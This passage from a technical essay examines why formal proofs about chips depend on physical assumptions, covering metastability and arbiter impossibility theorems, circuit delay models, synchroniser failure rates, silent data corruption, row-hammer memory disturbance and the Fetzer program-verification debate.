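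Newer work concentrates on timing. Eigner and colleagues derive formulas for the delay of a whole path from differential equations for its gates, and *Symbolic Timing Analysis of Digital Circuits Using Analytic Delay Functions* (2025) proposes feeding such formulas to automatic provers. Eigner and colleagues treat each delay as an exact function of the gate's parameters, with no uncertainty, because uncertainties would accumulate along a path. This is convenient for finding the cause of a timing fault, but a guarantee about manufactured chips would have to include the uncertainties.

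### Metastability

The conditional theorem requires every outside input to avoid the middle range, and a chip cannot always ensure this. A flip-flop holds its bit in a loop of two inverters, each of which drives the other. The loop has two stable states, with one inverter's output high and the other's low, and a third state in which both sit at the balance point of 0.5 volts. If the data input changes just as the flip-flop copies it, the loop can start very close to the balance point. It then drifts away:

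> distance from balance after time *t* = starting distance × e^(*t*/*τ*)

The time constant *τ* depends on the transistors. In simulations by Srinivas and colleagues, it was 106 picoseconds for a good design in a 130-nanometre process, and it can be shorter in newer processes. With *τ* = 20 picoseconds, a loop that starts a microvolt from balance takes about 230 picoseconds to get 0.1 volts away, and one that starts a million times closer takes about 510. No fixed time is enough for every starting point. Engineers call the state of lingering near balance metastability.

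A metastable voltage is dangerous because one gate may treat it as 0 while another treats it as 1. One part of a chip might then act as if a request had arrived while another part acts as if it had not. The digital model does not include this situation, so a proof in that model does not rule out the consequences.

Designers avoid metastability inside a single clocked circuit by controlling when signals change. They cannot control the timing of a signal from a button, a sensor or a circuit with a different clock. Ginosar (2011), in *Metastability and Synchronizers*, notes that one chip now often contains several clocks, so even signals that stay on the chip can cause metastability. Omohundro's proposal that a device shut down when its temperature leaves a safe range also involves turning a continuous quantity into a bit.

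The problem arises because a continuous function cannot take a connected range of inputs to two separate outputs without passing through values in between. Branicky (1993), in *Why You Can't Build an Arbiter*, points out that many people treat this fact as a complete proof, although one must first show that the device behaves continuously. He shows this for an arbiter, a circuit that reports which of two buttons was pressed first. If the presses are close together, either answer is acceptable, but the arbiter must give one by a fixed deadline.

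Suppose that such an arbiter exists. When the first button is well ahead, it gives one answer, and when the second is well ahead, it gives the other. Somewhere in between there must be two timings, differing by less than any amount *δ* we care to choose, that lead to different answers. Branicky models the arbiter by differential equations with limited gain, which means that two nearby states can move apart by a factor of at most e^(*Lt*) in time *t*, for some constant *L*. The two answers have to be a fixed distance apart by the deadline, so

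> fixed distance ≤ constant × *δ* × e^(*L* × deadline)

But *δ* can be as small as we like while everything else stays the same, so the inequality eventually fails. No such arbiter exists.

Solving the same inequality for the deadline shows that an arbiter needs roughly ln(1/*δ*)/*L* to separate presses *δ* apart. Branicky describes an idealised device that achieves this time. Halving the gap adds only a fixed amount of time, so very close presses are rarely a problem, but an exact tie can take for ever to resolve.

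Adding a third answer, such as "too close to call", doesn't help, because the arbiter would then have to distinguish "too close to call" from "first button", and the same argument applies at that boundary. An earlier theorem by Leonard Marino covers the general case. *Metastability-Containing Circuits* (2016) summarises it as showing that no digital circuit can reliably avoid, resolve or detect metastability.

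Yet the company Blended Integrated Circuit Systems (2010) states in a set of slides that one can detect when a circuit has settled. The two claims are compatible because a detector can raise a signal once the loop has moved well away from balance, even though nobody can predict when that will happen. A clocked circuit that reads the signal has the original problem again, so the detector is useful only to circuits that can wait for its signal.

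These results depend on the choice of device model. Branicky notes that some reasonable-looking models mixing discrete and continuous variables do allow perfect arbiters. Someone who took one of those models as an axiom could validly prove that a perfect arbiter exists.

### Mendler and Stroup's theorem

One might hope that an arbiter with no deadline could be perfect. In 1993 Mendler and Stroup showed in *Newtonian Arbiters Cannot be Proven Correct* that it cannot. In their example, two processors with independent clocks share a set of wires, and each must ask an arbiter before transmitting. If both transmit at once, they corrupt each other's signals. The ideal arbiter satisfies five axioms:

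- **Closure:** requests can arrive at any time, with any gap between them.
- **Liveness:** if requests last long enough, the arbiter eventually grants one of them, though it may take as long as it needs.
- **Dominance:** the arbiter does not withdraw a grant while the request lasts.
- **Reset:** once a request has ended, the arbiter withdraws the grant within a fixed time.
- **Mutual exclusion:** the arbiter never grants both requests at once.

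Mendler and Stroup also assume continuous physics, meaning that the device's voltages change continuously over time and a small enough change in the input signals causes only a small change in the outputs. They prove that any such device that satisfies the first four axioms must violate the fifth by granting both requests in some cases where two compete.

To see why, imagine a square in which each point represents a pair of arrival times for two requests that never end. A point is red if the arbiter eventually grants the first request and blue if it eventually grants the second, and it can be both. Liveness ensures that every point has at least one colour, and that each colour appears somewhere, since a request that arrives long before the other must be granted. Continuity ensures that every red point has a small red disc around it, because the grant voltage is clearly high at some moment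 and a tiny change in the arrival times leaves it high. Every blue point has a small blue disc around it for the same reason.

A square is in one piece, so two regions of this kind cannot cover it without overlapping. At a point in the overlap, the arbiter eventually grants both requests. Dominance prevents it from withdrawing either grant, so both processors have permission to transmit from some time on. The overlap contains a whole disc of arrival times, so this failure would not require an infinitely precise coincidence.

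Mendler and Stroup show that all five axioms are consistent in a digital model by describing a small machine, with discrete steps and discrete voltages, that satisfies them. A verifier could validly prove that machine correct, though no device with continuous physics could match it. Mendler and Stroup warn that a verification library might contain both an ideal arbiter and the assumption that its behaviour is continuous. These contradict each other, so every statement about the arbiter would be provable, as with the short circuit in the switch model.

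The theorem allows for arbiters that never grant both requests. A designer can keep this property, mutual exclusion, by giving up liveness, so that the arbiter sometimes takes for ever to decide. Mitchell (1996), in *Proving Newtonian Arbiters Correct, almost surely*, studies two arbiters of this kind, including a widely used design by Charles Seitz. "Almost surely" means "with probability one". An exact tie can leave the arbiter undecided for ever, but exact ties have probability zero if the arrival times vary smoothly. Mendler and Stroup themselves accept that engineers can bring the failure rate below any positive limit.

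### Timing models that allow the impossible

A digital model also needs rules for delays, and the usual rules conflict with these theorems. A pure delay passes on every change after a fixed time. An inertial delay also removes pulses shorter than some minimum length. Függer, Nowak and Schmid (2013), in *Unfaithful Glitch Propagation in Existing Binary Circuit Models*, tested such rules on a problem called short-pulse filtration. The circuit receives a single pulse of any length and must never output a pulse shorter than some fixed minimum. It must output nothing when it receives no pulse, and must respond to at least some pulses. A harder version adds a deadline for the output to stop changing.

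Real circuits can solve the version without a deadline. A storage loop captures long pulses but not short ones, and a pulse of a critical length makes it metastable. A second gate, with a threshold above the metastable voltage, keeps the final output at 0 until the loop has clearly settled on 1. No real circuit can solve the version with a deadline, because we could use such a circuit to build a storage loop that always settles in time, which Marino's work rules out.

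The digital models give different answers. With pure delays alone, no circuit can solve even the version without a deadline. The output at any moment depends on the input at only a finite number of earlier moments, and Függer and colleagues can always produce an output pulse that is too short by shifting the input pulse.

An inertial delay makes the version with a deadline easy. Suppose a loop feeds its output back after 5 picoseconds, and the next gate removes pulses shorter than 10 picoseconds. An input pulse of at least 5 picoseconds lasts until its delayed copy arrives, which locks the loop at 1. A shorter pulse circulates as a series of short pulses, all of which the next gate removes. In this model, the final output is always clean and on time. But the inertial rule distinguishes with infinite sharpness between pulses just below the minimum length and pulses just above it, which no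 continuous circuit can do.

Using inertial delays, one could therefore prove that a circuit always settles in time, even though no real circuit can. Eigner and colleagues report that most leading tools still use pure or inertial delays. These models are acceptable when signals change only at safe times, but not where metastability is possible.

Függer, Najvirt and colleagues (2014), in *Faithful Glitch Propagation in Binary Circuit Models*, repaired the mismatch with the involution delay model. Signals are still 0 or 1, but the delay *δ* of each change depends on the time *T* since the gate's last output change. For a gate that charges a capacitance through a resistance and has its threshold at half the supply voltage, their formula simplifies to

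> *δ*(*T*) = *T*p + *τ* ln(2 − e^(−(*T* + *T*p)/*τ*))

Here *T*p is a fixed delay, and *τ* is the resistance multiplied by the capacitance. An involution is a function that is its own inverse, and −*δ* is one because applying it twice to *T* gives back *T*.

If a pulse of length *D* reaches such a gate after a long quiet period, the formula gives an output pulse of length

> *τ* ln(e^(*D*/*τ*) − 1)

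With *τ* = 10 picoseconds, a pulse of 30 picoseconds comes out at about 29.5, one of 10 comes out at 5.4, and one of 7 comes out at 0.14. Pulses shorter than about 6.9 picoseconds vanish because the voltage never reaches the threshold. Unlike under the inertial rule, the output width falls continuously to zero as the input pulse gets shorter.

Függer and colleagues proved that circuits in the involution model, like real circuits, can solve short-pulse filtration only when there is no deadline. The settling time grows logarithmically as the pulse length approaches the critical length, in agreement with Branicky. *A Faithful Binary Circuit Model with Adversarial Noise* (2020) shows that the match with real circuits still holds when an adversary can disturb the delays within certain limits. *Faithful Dynamic Timing Analysis of Digital Circuits Using Continuous Thresholded Mode-Switched ODEs*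 (2024) extends the continuity result to gates described by broader kinds of differential equation. The model matches real circuits in what is possible in principle, but engineers still need to fit the delays to a particular process.

Mendler and Stroup found that an arbiter cannot be perfect even without a deadline, while Függer and colleagues found that a pulse filter can be perfect if it has no deadline. The results are compatible because the filter is not required to decide. If a pulse of exactly the critical length leaves the storage loop metastable for ever, the output can stay at 0, which is allowed. The liveness axiom requires an arbiter that receives two lasting requests to grant one eventually. Without that axiom, the arbiter too could keep both outputs at 0.

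This does not contradict an older theorem by Barros and Johnson, which shows that one can build an arbiter from an inertial delay and vice versa. Mendler and Stroup note that the theorem assumes an upper limit on the arbiter's response time, and under that limit it is impossible to build either device.

### How long to wait

When a signal comes from outside a clocked circuit, engineers pass it through a synchroniser, usually a row of flip-flops, and wait before using it. The chance that the signal is still metastable falls exponentially with the waiting time *t*. The standard formula for the mean time between failures is

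> mean time between failures = e^(*t*/*τ*)/(*T*w × *f*c × *f*d)

The clock rises *f*c times a second and the data changes *f*d times a second. *T*w is the length of the window around each clock rise in which a change in the data can cause metastability. If the changes come at random, an average of *T*w × *f*c × *f*d of them fall in the window each second, and the circuit is still unsettled after time *t* in a fraction e^(−*t*/*τ*) of those cases.

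Let *τ* and *T*w both be 20 picoseconds, with a clock at 1 gigahertz and data that changes 100 million times a second. The data then hits the window two million times a second. A wait of 400 picoseconds is 20*τ*, and

> e²⁰/2,000,000 ≈ 240 seconds

so the synchroniser fails about every four minutes. Doubling the wait to 800 picoseconds gives e⁴⁰/2,000,000 seconds, or about 3,700 years. That is for one synchroniser, however. A million chips with one each would have a failure somewhere about every 33 hours.

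The result is very sensitive to *τ*. If *τ* is really 25 picoseconds, the synchroniser would fail about every 15 months instead of every 3,700 years. Engineers who measured one 65-nanometre circuit found a *τ* of about 100 picoseconds when they had expected less than 30. With that value, the same synchroniser would fail every 1.5 milliseconds. A modest error in the device model can therefore matter far more in a synchroniser than in ordinary logic, where noise margins absorb it.

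Long periods of metastability are also hard to test directly. In *Experimental Verification of Fast Voltage Droop Correction Circuits*, Srinivas, Jones and colleagues (2026) estimated how long their test chip would have to run to produce one lasting about 9 nanoseconds. Even with a cautious *τ* of 300 picoseconds and an attempt at every clock cycle, they expected to wait more than a day, and they could not have distinguished the event from noise. Engineers instead measure the common, short cases and extrapolate, assuming that the exponential law still holds for longer ones.

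The formula assumes that the data changes independently of the clock, but an attacker could violate this assumption. Kinniment (2009) warns that inputs can be "malicious", meaning they cause metastability every time. Suppose an attacker can hit the window at every one of the billion clock rises each second and aim to within 1 picosecond of the critical moment. The first ability makes failures 500 times as frequent and the second another 20 times, so the time between failures falls from 3,700 years to about four and a half months. But waiting another 200 picoseconds multiplies that time by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which more than offsets the attack.

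This defence relies on noise. In equations without noise, an attacker with perfect timing could hold the loop at its balance point for ever. In a real circuit, small random fluctuations limit how closely anyone can bring the loop to that point, and the proof must assume a lower limit on their size. It also needs an upper limit on *τ*, though an attacker may be able to raise *τ* by lowering the supply voltage.

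### Designs that tolerate metastability

Waiting is the usual remedy, but how well it works depends on the circuit's design. *Eleven Ways to Boost Your Synchronizer* (Beer and Ginosar, 2014) recommends small flip-flops with short wires between them and without the usual extra circuits for testing and resetting. Blended Integrated Circuit Systems lists using two flip-flops in parallel as a common mistake. Both may receive the same doubtful signal, and one can settle on 0 while the other settles on 1.

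Another approach is to arrange the logic so that a metastable bit cannot affect the result. Consider a circuit that uses a bit *s* to select between two inputs, *a* and *b*:

> output = (*a* and *s*) or (*b* and not *s*)

If *a* and *b* are both 1, the output should be 1 whatever *s* is, but a metastable *s* can make both halves of the formula uncertain. Adding "or (*a* and *b*)" fixes this, because the new term is a definite 1. *Codes for Metastability-Containing Addition* (2026) explains that such circuits can provably contain the uncertainty without resolving it. But containing metastability can make a circuit exponentially larger.

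Srinivas and colleagues used containment in a circuit that slows a chip's clock when its supply voltage drops. The circuit has no time to wait for a synchroniser, and the voltage may be on the border between acceptable and too low. If a flip-flop becomes metastable, the circuit may add the extra delay late and divide it between two clock pulses. Either pulse is safe, since the voltage was only borderline. Marino's theorem does not apply because the circuit does not have to give a yes-or-no answer at a fixed time. On the test chip, they varied the input around the critical level in steps as small as a millivolt, and the clock signal stayed clean in every test. They could not tell whether any flip-flop had become metastable.

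Designers of secure hardware can often make a similar choice. For the chip that guards a DNA synthesis machine, blocking every forbidden sequence matters much more than passing every permitted one by a deadline. If the chip does nothing until its inputs have settled, a proof can guarantee, within the circuit model, that no forbidden sequence gets through. If the chip has to act at a fixed time, a proof can only bound the probability of failure, given bounds on *τ* and on how precisely an attacker can time the inputs.

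That limit can be extremely small. The chip could easily spend 10 nanoseconds on each incoming signal, which is 500*τ* if *τ* is 20 picoseconds. The chance that a signal is still metastable after that is around one in 10²¹⁷, so a random bit flip is a far more likely cause of a wrong answer.

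## Random faults and disturbances that circuit models leave out

The equations that engineers use to prove a gate correct usually leave out radiation, ageing and the influence of neighbouring memory cells. All of these can change the value of a bit, so omitting them is a problem for the fourth premise, that nothing relevant is left out. A proof can allow for the random ones by giving a probability, but others are interactions that nobody thought to include.

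### Faults that physics makes random

Electrons in a warm circuit never stop jostling, so the voltage on every wire fluctuates slightly. The typical size of this thermal noise on a wire with capacitance *C* at temperature *T* is

> √(*kT*/*C*)

With the 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ farads used earlier for a gate's load, the noise is about 1.9 millivolts at room temperature. A noise margin of 0.3 volts is about 160 times as large, and the chance that the noise exceeds it at a given moment is around 10⁻⁵⁷⁰⁰. The chance is never zero, and it grows quickly as circuits shrink. With a capacitance of 10⁻¹⁶ farads and a margin of 50 millivolts, the chance is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. A chip with a billion such gates, each used a billion times a second, would make thousands of errors every second.

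Particle strikes are a bigger problem for real chips. Cosmic rays create showers of neutrons in the atmosphere, and traces of radioactive material in a chip's packaging emit alpha particles. A particle that deposits a million electronvolts in silicon frees about 280,000 electrons. The wire above, charged to 1 volt, holds the charge of only about 7,500 electrons, so a small fraction of the freed electrons can change its bit. Quantum mechanics gives only the probability that a radioactive atom will decay in the next hour, so even someone with perfect knowledge of the packaging could not predict when a strike will come.

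Chips also wear out, because currents gradually alter the materials they flow through. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied defective GPUs at ByteDance. The GPU vendor's analysis suggested that repeated heavy computation had changed the resistance of some circuits until they made arithmetic errors.

A theorem about a gate therefore has to take a weaker form, as it already did for metastability:

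> IF the conditions of use hold, THEN the gate outputs 1 with probability at least 1 − *ε*

Verifiers can still combine such theorems. If a computation uses *m* gate operations, the probability that at least one fails is at most *mε*, whether or not the faults are related. But a billion gates working for one second at a gigahertz perform about 10¹⁸ operations. Keeping the total risk below one in a million therefore requires *ε* below 10⁻²⁴, which is far too small to measure on a single gate. *ε* also depends on the surroundings. Neutrons are a few hundred times as common at an airliner's cruising height as at sea level, so the conditions of use must include altitude.

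### Processors that miscalculate without warning

A broken processor can keep running, although software engineers usually assume it will crash. In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Hochschild, Turner and colleagues described "mercurial" processor cores at Google, which seemed to work normally but occasionally gave wrong answers. They found a few in every several thousand machines. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), from Facebook, reported hundreds of faulty processors among hundreds of thousands of machines over 18 months. The suspected cause is usually a small manufacturing defect that the factory's tests missed.

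These defects now cause more faults than radiation does. According to Meta (2025), engineers have reduced bit flips of the kind cosmic rays cause to about one fault per million devices, while silent miscalculations affect about one device in a thousand.

Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, give a similar figure for Google's data centres, about 1,000 miscalculating chips per million. In tests of known bad processors, the median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours, or one every 51 days. For a fleet of 100,000 chips, that gives

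> 100,000 × 0.001 = 100 defective chips
>
> 100 × 0.00082 wrong outputs per hour × 24 hours ≈ 2 wrong outputs per day

This estimate is rough because the total depends on the mean rate, which a few very bad chips could raise far above the median.

About 999 in every 1,000 chips have no known defect of this kind, and the remaining one errs every couple of months and keeps doing so. The fleet's two errors a day average out to one error per chip about every 140 years, but no actual chip errs at that rate. Because a defective chip keeps making errors, running a program again on the same chip is a poor way to check for a wrong answer.

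Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs. When engineers replayed the computation that had exposed a fault, some GPUs got it wrong every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million attempts. In one incident, a GPU calculated the remainder of a division incorrectly, and the program then tried to read beyond the end of a table. Correct arithmetic would have prevented this, because a remainder is always smaller than the divisor.

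Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective devices. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in testing before the GPUs went into service, and 40% appeared about a year afterwards. So a manufacturer who tests every chip before sale still doesn't know each chip's *ε* in later years. ByteDance now looks for defective GPUs by running identical work on two groups of machines and comparing the results, which has resolved 40 incidents.

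### Reliable circuits from unreliable parts

The theory of using copies to catch errors goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In lectures published as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) showed how to build a circuit that is more reliable than its parts. The simplest method is to build three copies and let a voting gate choose the majority answer. Suppose that each copy is wrong with probability *η* and the voting gate fails with probability *ε*. At least two copies are wrong with probability 3*η*² − 2*η*³, so the final answer is wrong with probability

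> *ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)(3*η*² − 2*η*³)

If *η* is 1% and *ε* is 0.1%, the result is about 0.13%. Repeated voting can hold errors down only if *ε* is below one in six, and von Neumann's full construction for an arbitrary circuit requires *ε* to be below 0.73%. That construction also triples the number of gates with every extra step between input and output, so a calculation 160 steps long would need about 10⁷⁶ times as many.

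Voting also cannot make the answer more reliable than the last gate. Von Neumann avoided this limitation by carrying each bit on a bundle of wires. The bundle counts as 1 if at least 93% of its wires carry 1, and as 0 if at most 7% do. After each operation, a restoring stage shuffles the wires and combines them in small groups, which moves a bundle that is mostly 1 closer to being entirely 1. Ordinary gates restore voltages in much the same way, turning a poor 0 or 1 into a good one.

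With an *ε* of 0.5%, a bundle of 1,000 wires fails in about 3% of operations, but one of 20,000 wires fails less than once in 10¹⁸. Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors, and called the method impractical for the technology of the time. Engineers mostly use the threefold vote instead. Lyons and Vanderkulk analysed its use in computers in 1962, including the effect of failures in the voting circuits.

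All these figures assume that each gate fails independently of the others with the same fixed probability. Von Neumann called the fixed probability unrealistic, since a gate's chance of failing may depend on its inputs, history and environment. The assumption of independence matters even more. Suppose that each of three copies fails once in a million operations. If the failures are independent, two copies fail together about three times in a trillion operations. But if one failure in ten comes from a shared cause that affects all three copies in the same way, such as a drop in the supply voltage, the vote is wrong about once in ten million operations, which is over 30,000 times as often.

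In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that a single defect in a GPU tends to cause related errors. They used over three million hours of simulation to study permanent defects in the logic gates of a data-centre GPU. More than 60% of the bit-flip events changed more than one bit, and the wrong results tended to recur at regular intervals in memory. A proof that assumed that output bits fail independently would badly underestimate the risk of several errors occurring together.

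Faults are more likely to be independent on separate chips than in copies on one chip, because separate chips are unlikely to have the same manufacturing defect. This is probably why ByteDance's comparisons work. Such comparisons would not reveal a design error that every chip shares, and an attacker who can heat all the copies or lower their voltage can make them fail together.

Stored information also decays and, as Gács (1986) puts it, "must be actively maintained". If a stored bit flips with probability *ε* at each step, the probability that it is correct after *s* steps is ½ + ½(1 − 2*ε*)ˢ. If *ε* is 0.5%, this probability falls to 68% after 100 steps and eventually approaches 50%, which is no better than guessing.

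### How row-hammer changes memory

The main memory in most computers, called DRAM, needs this kind of maintenance even when nothing goes wrong. Each cell stores a bit as electric charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to refresh each cell by reading the bit and restoring the charge, typically every 64 milliseconds.

Cells lie in rows, and the chip "opens" a row by raising the voltage on a wire that runs along it. Opening and closing a row slightly disturbs the cells in nearby rows. Row-hammer happens when a row is opened and closed so often between refreshes that some of those cells lose enough charge for their bits to flip.

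Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014) were the first to show how widespread the problem was, in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*. They tested 129 memory modules (972 chips) from three major manufacturers. Purpose-built equipment controlled every access to the memory, and a heated chamber kept the temperature near 50 °C. They filled each module with a known pattern, opened and closed its rows repeatedly, and looked for changed bits.

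Errors appeared in 110 of the 129 modules, including every one made in 2012 or 2013. In the most sensitive of three modules studied closely, opening a row only 139,000 times was enough to cause an error, and in the worst module about one cell in 1,700 could flip. Reading a row many times while it stayed open caused no errors, so the cause was the repeated change of voltage on the row's wire.

Kim and colleagues showed experimentally that the disturbance occurs, but could not determine exactly how it reaches the neighbouring cells. The changing voltage may partly switch on the transistors in the next row, or speed up leakage through tiny unwanted connections between cells. Fast electrons may also escape into neighbouring rows and damage them or alter their charge.

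### Valid proofs about a memory that does not exist

A formal model usually represents memory as a function *m* that gives the value at each address. If a program writes the value *v* at address *a*, the new memory *m*′ is

> *m*′(*x*) = *v* if *x* = *a*, and *m*′(*x*) = *m*(*x*) otherwise

Reading leaves *m* unchanged. The word "otherwise" means that a write affects no other cell on the chip, which is a large claim about physics. The claim is easy to miss because it is part of the definition of memory and may not appear among the theorem's conditions of use.

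Suppose someone uses this model to prove that an operating system prevents one program from altering another's data. Row-hammer leaves the proof valid, but the computer's memory doesn't follow the rule the proof relies on. In *RowHammer*, Mutlu and Kim describe the effect as perhaps the first circuit failure to create a widespread security problem.

Error correction is an obvious defence, but the usual code corrects only one wrong bit in each 64-bit word and reliably detects only two. In one of Kim and colleagues' modules, about 182,000 words had two errors and more than 2,000 had three or more. Scattering the same number of errors at random would give almost exactly these totals. The errors were therefore nearly independent in position, and the code failed because hammering made them so common. Measuring *ε* in ordinary use would not have revealed this error rate.

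### Row-hammer in 2025 and 2026

Smaller cells have made memory much more sensitive. *RowHammer Vulnerability Counter (RVC)* (2026) puts the number of row openings needed to flip a bit at about 140,000 a decade ago and a speculated 500 or so in the latest DDR5, the current standard for computer memory. Even harmless programs can exceed such a low limit. *ScaleDisturb* (2026) describes DDR5's countermeasure, in which the chip counts how often each row opens and signals that it needs time for protective refreshes when the count approaches a limit.

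Attacks have also spread to GPUs. *An Empirical Framework for Quantifying DRAM Read-Disturbance-Induced System Failure Probability (QRD)* (2026) cites practical attacks on GPU memory and on DDR5. Amir (2026), in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*, writes that Nvidia had recommended error correction for a year to protect its GPUs. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) then reported an attack that defeated error correction on an Nvidia workstation GPU and took full control of the host computer.

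Defences can also degrade memory performance. *JENGA* (2026) shows that attackers can exploit the counting countermeasures to make memory's response times unpredictable, which matters for systems with strict deadlines. In October 2026 AMD slowed down DDR5 memory as a precaution against row-hammer. Antipov (2026), in *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки*, notes that no real incidents had occurred but ordinary users had already felt the effects.

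### Adding the missing effect to the model

Advocates of physics-based proofs can reply that the old rule for memory was simply wrong and that verifiers should replace it:

> IF the chip opens no nearby row more than *N* times between refreshes of a cell, THEN the cell changes only when a program writes to it

A designer could then prove that the chip's counters keep every row below *N*. This is an improvement because the theorem's condition is now one that people can test and hardware can enforce.

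The value of *N* still comes from measurement, and an outdated value can ruin the guarantee. Kim and colleagues proposed a defence in which opening a row sometimes triggers a refresh of its neighbours, at random. Suppose each opening has a one-in-a-thousand chance of refreshing a given neighbour. The chance that the neighbour gets no refresh is about 10⁻⁶⁰ during 139,000 openings but 61% during 500. The defence is therefore useless for the newer memory, even though the calculation is still valid.

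The rule is also incomplete. In an effect called RowPress, a row disturbs its neighbours by staying open for a long time, so limiting the number of openings is not enough. *ColumnDisturb* (2025) demonstrated a different effect, in which a row disturbs cells that share its columns. The experiments covered 216 DDR4 chips and four HBM2 chips, an older generation of the stacked memory used with AI processors. The disturbance reached across as many as three subarrays, the blocks into which a chip divides its rows, so the affected cells need not be "nearby". In some chips, bits flipped under normal operating conditions and refresh schedules.

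Both effects get worse as cells shrink. *ColumnKeeper* (2026) reports that all rows in one manufacturer's newer chips are vulnerable to RowPress, compared with about 60% in its older ones. A verifier can add limits for both effects to the rule, but the rule's history gives little reason to think the list will then be complete.

### What could show that the list is complete

Knowing about a kind of fault has not been enough to prevent it. Memory manufacturers had known about disturbance errors since the Intel 1103, the first commercial DRAM chip. They isolated cells better and tested chips for disturbance errors before selling them, but chips vulnerable to row-hammer, one such error, still reached customers.

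Testing can put an upper bound on the probability of unknown effects. If *n* independent trials produce no failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below about 3/*n*. But there are far too many patterns of use to test them all, so an attacker can choose one that the testers did not try. Meta regularly tests its whole fleet of servers and still writes of "unknown unknowns" among hardware faults.

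Physical law offers a better starting point. If Carroll is right, the Core Theory includes every force that matters in a chip, so a proof doesn't need to account for undiscovered forces acting on memory cells. RowHammer, RowPress and ColumnDisturb all follow from known physics, but people lacked a list of the ways known forces could act in a memory chip's complicated arrangement of silicon and metal.

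Conservation of charge might make that list unnecessary. A cell's capacitor can lose charge only if a current crosses a closed surface drawn around it, whatever the cause. If one could prove that the total current across that surface stays below a certain limit for 64 milliseconds, the cell would keep enough charge, and the proof would cover even undiscovered kinds of leakage. This seems the most promising use of physical law for the fourth premise.

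Proving the limit would be hard because the current depends on microscopic defects and trapped charges that differ from cell to cell, and on the voltages that the rest of the chip applies. Charge conservation does not determine the size of this current, just as it did not determine the current in a transistor. The proof would also have to cover the circuit that reads the cell, since that circuit could misread an intact charge. Omohundro's plan to characterise every dangerous pattern of memory accesses would need such a limit, because a model built only around the effects known in 2024 would have missed ColumnDisturb.

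A designer can make the bound easier to prove by leaving a much larger margin. Most of the 19 modules without errors in the 2014 experiment were among the oldest from their manufacturers, and presumably had larger cells. Large cells hold more charge and sit further apart, so an unknown effect has to be stronger to flip them. Memory with large cells, like the larger transistors, would suit the chip that guards a DNA synthesis machine, because that chip needs little memory. Engineers would still have to judge how much margin to leave for undiscovered effects.

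## Whether a proof can be about a particular chip

Even if the designers of a memory chip knew every physical effect that could disturb it and had proved that their design copes with all of them, their proof would be about a description of the chip. A chip can differ from its description because of a factory error or because an attacker made it differ. The fifth premise, that this chip fits its description, concerns a single physical object. In the late 1980s, computer scientists argued bitterly about whether a proof can establish anything about such an object.

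### Fetzer's argument

The philosopher James Fetzer started the dispute. Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, argued that proof could never be a generally applicable and completely reliable way to guarantee how a program performs. He was writing about software, but the argument depends on the machines that run it, so it applies to chips too. It has three premises:

1. The purpose of verifying a program is to guarantee what happens when a computer runs it.
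2. A proof gives certainty only about abstract objects, such as numbers and algorithms.
3. A running computer is a physical system of causes and effects, and people can learn how such a system behaves only from experience, which never gives certainty.

It follows that no proof can guarantee what a machine will do. Fetzer added that people should not pursue verification in the false belief that it provides such a guarantee.

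Fetzer's main target was Tony Hoare, who had called programming an exact science in 1969. Hoare wrote that one can in principle deduce all the consequences of executing a program from its text. Barwise's *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989) quoted this passage but left out Hoare's qualification "in any given environment", as a reader soon pointed out. Barwise replied that an environment can be either a physical computer or a mathematical model of one. Fetzer's argument succeeds if Hoare meant the physical computer and fails if he meant the model.

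A much angrier response from ten verification researchers, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". Their most serious objection was to the first premise. They said nobody in the field claimed absolute certainty about hardware, so Fetzer had attacked a straw man. Fetzer answered that Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra had made such claims in print.

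The computer scientist John McCarthy's reply, *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), suggests that both sides were partly right. McCarthy writes that the field's goal is to eliminate the testing of programs on individual cases, but he also lists ways a verified program can still go wrong, including a broken machine, a manual that describes the machine incorrectly and a faulty compiler.

### A counterexample and a comparison with physics

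Peter Ladkin, who works on the safety of computer systems, thinks a few lines are enough to refute Fetzer. Verifiers compare a program with a specification, and Ladkin (2019) points out in *Fetzer* that a specification may be true whatever happens, such as "the program prints 7 or it does not print 7". Every program meets this specification on every computer, and the proof takes one step. Ladkin once used his own refrigerator, which had no plug, as the system, and it also passed.

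A proof can therefore be about a physical object, and Fetzer was wrong if he meant that no such proof exists. But the counterexample does not refute his claim about a generally applicable method. A useful specification rules out something that matter could do. For instance, a factory could produce a transistor that never switches on, so a proof that a chip adds correctly has to assume that its transistors can switch on, and only observation can support that assumption.

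Another reply is that proofs are about models but are still useful. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025), Paulson observes that physicists have proved theorems about models ever since Newton derived the motions of the planets from three laws. Nobody can prove that the planets will obey those laws tomorrow, yet Newton's theory was accurate enough to land people on the moon. Paulson concludes that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to abandon testing altogether.

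This argument is convincing but limited. To predict an eclipse, astronomers need Newton's laws and also measurements of where the Moon is and how fast it is moving. In a proof about a chip, the fifth premise has a role similar to these measurements, and the success of physics in general does not show that anyone has measured the chip.

William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young, three of Fetzer's critics, argued that the gap between a physical gate and its mathematical counterpart is too small to worry about. How small the gap is depends on what causes it. Thermal noise almost never exceeds a good noise margin, but about one chip in a thousand in large data centres miscalculates because of a defect.

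Barwise used the term "Fallacy of Identification" for confusing a model with the thing it represents. A theorem about a model applies to the world if the model fits closely enough. There is usually no way to prove that it fits, but there can be very good evidence. So the proof shows that the chip meets its specification if the description and the other assumptions are true, and support for those assumptions has to come from evidence.

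One can express this as a rule about probabilities. Let *d*₁ be the probability that the proof contains an undetected error, and let *d*₂, *d*₃ and so on be the probabilities that each of its assumptions is false. Then

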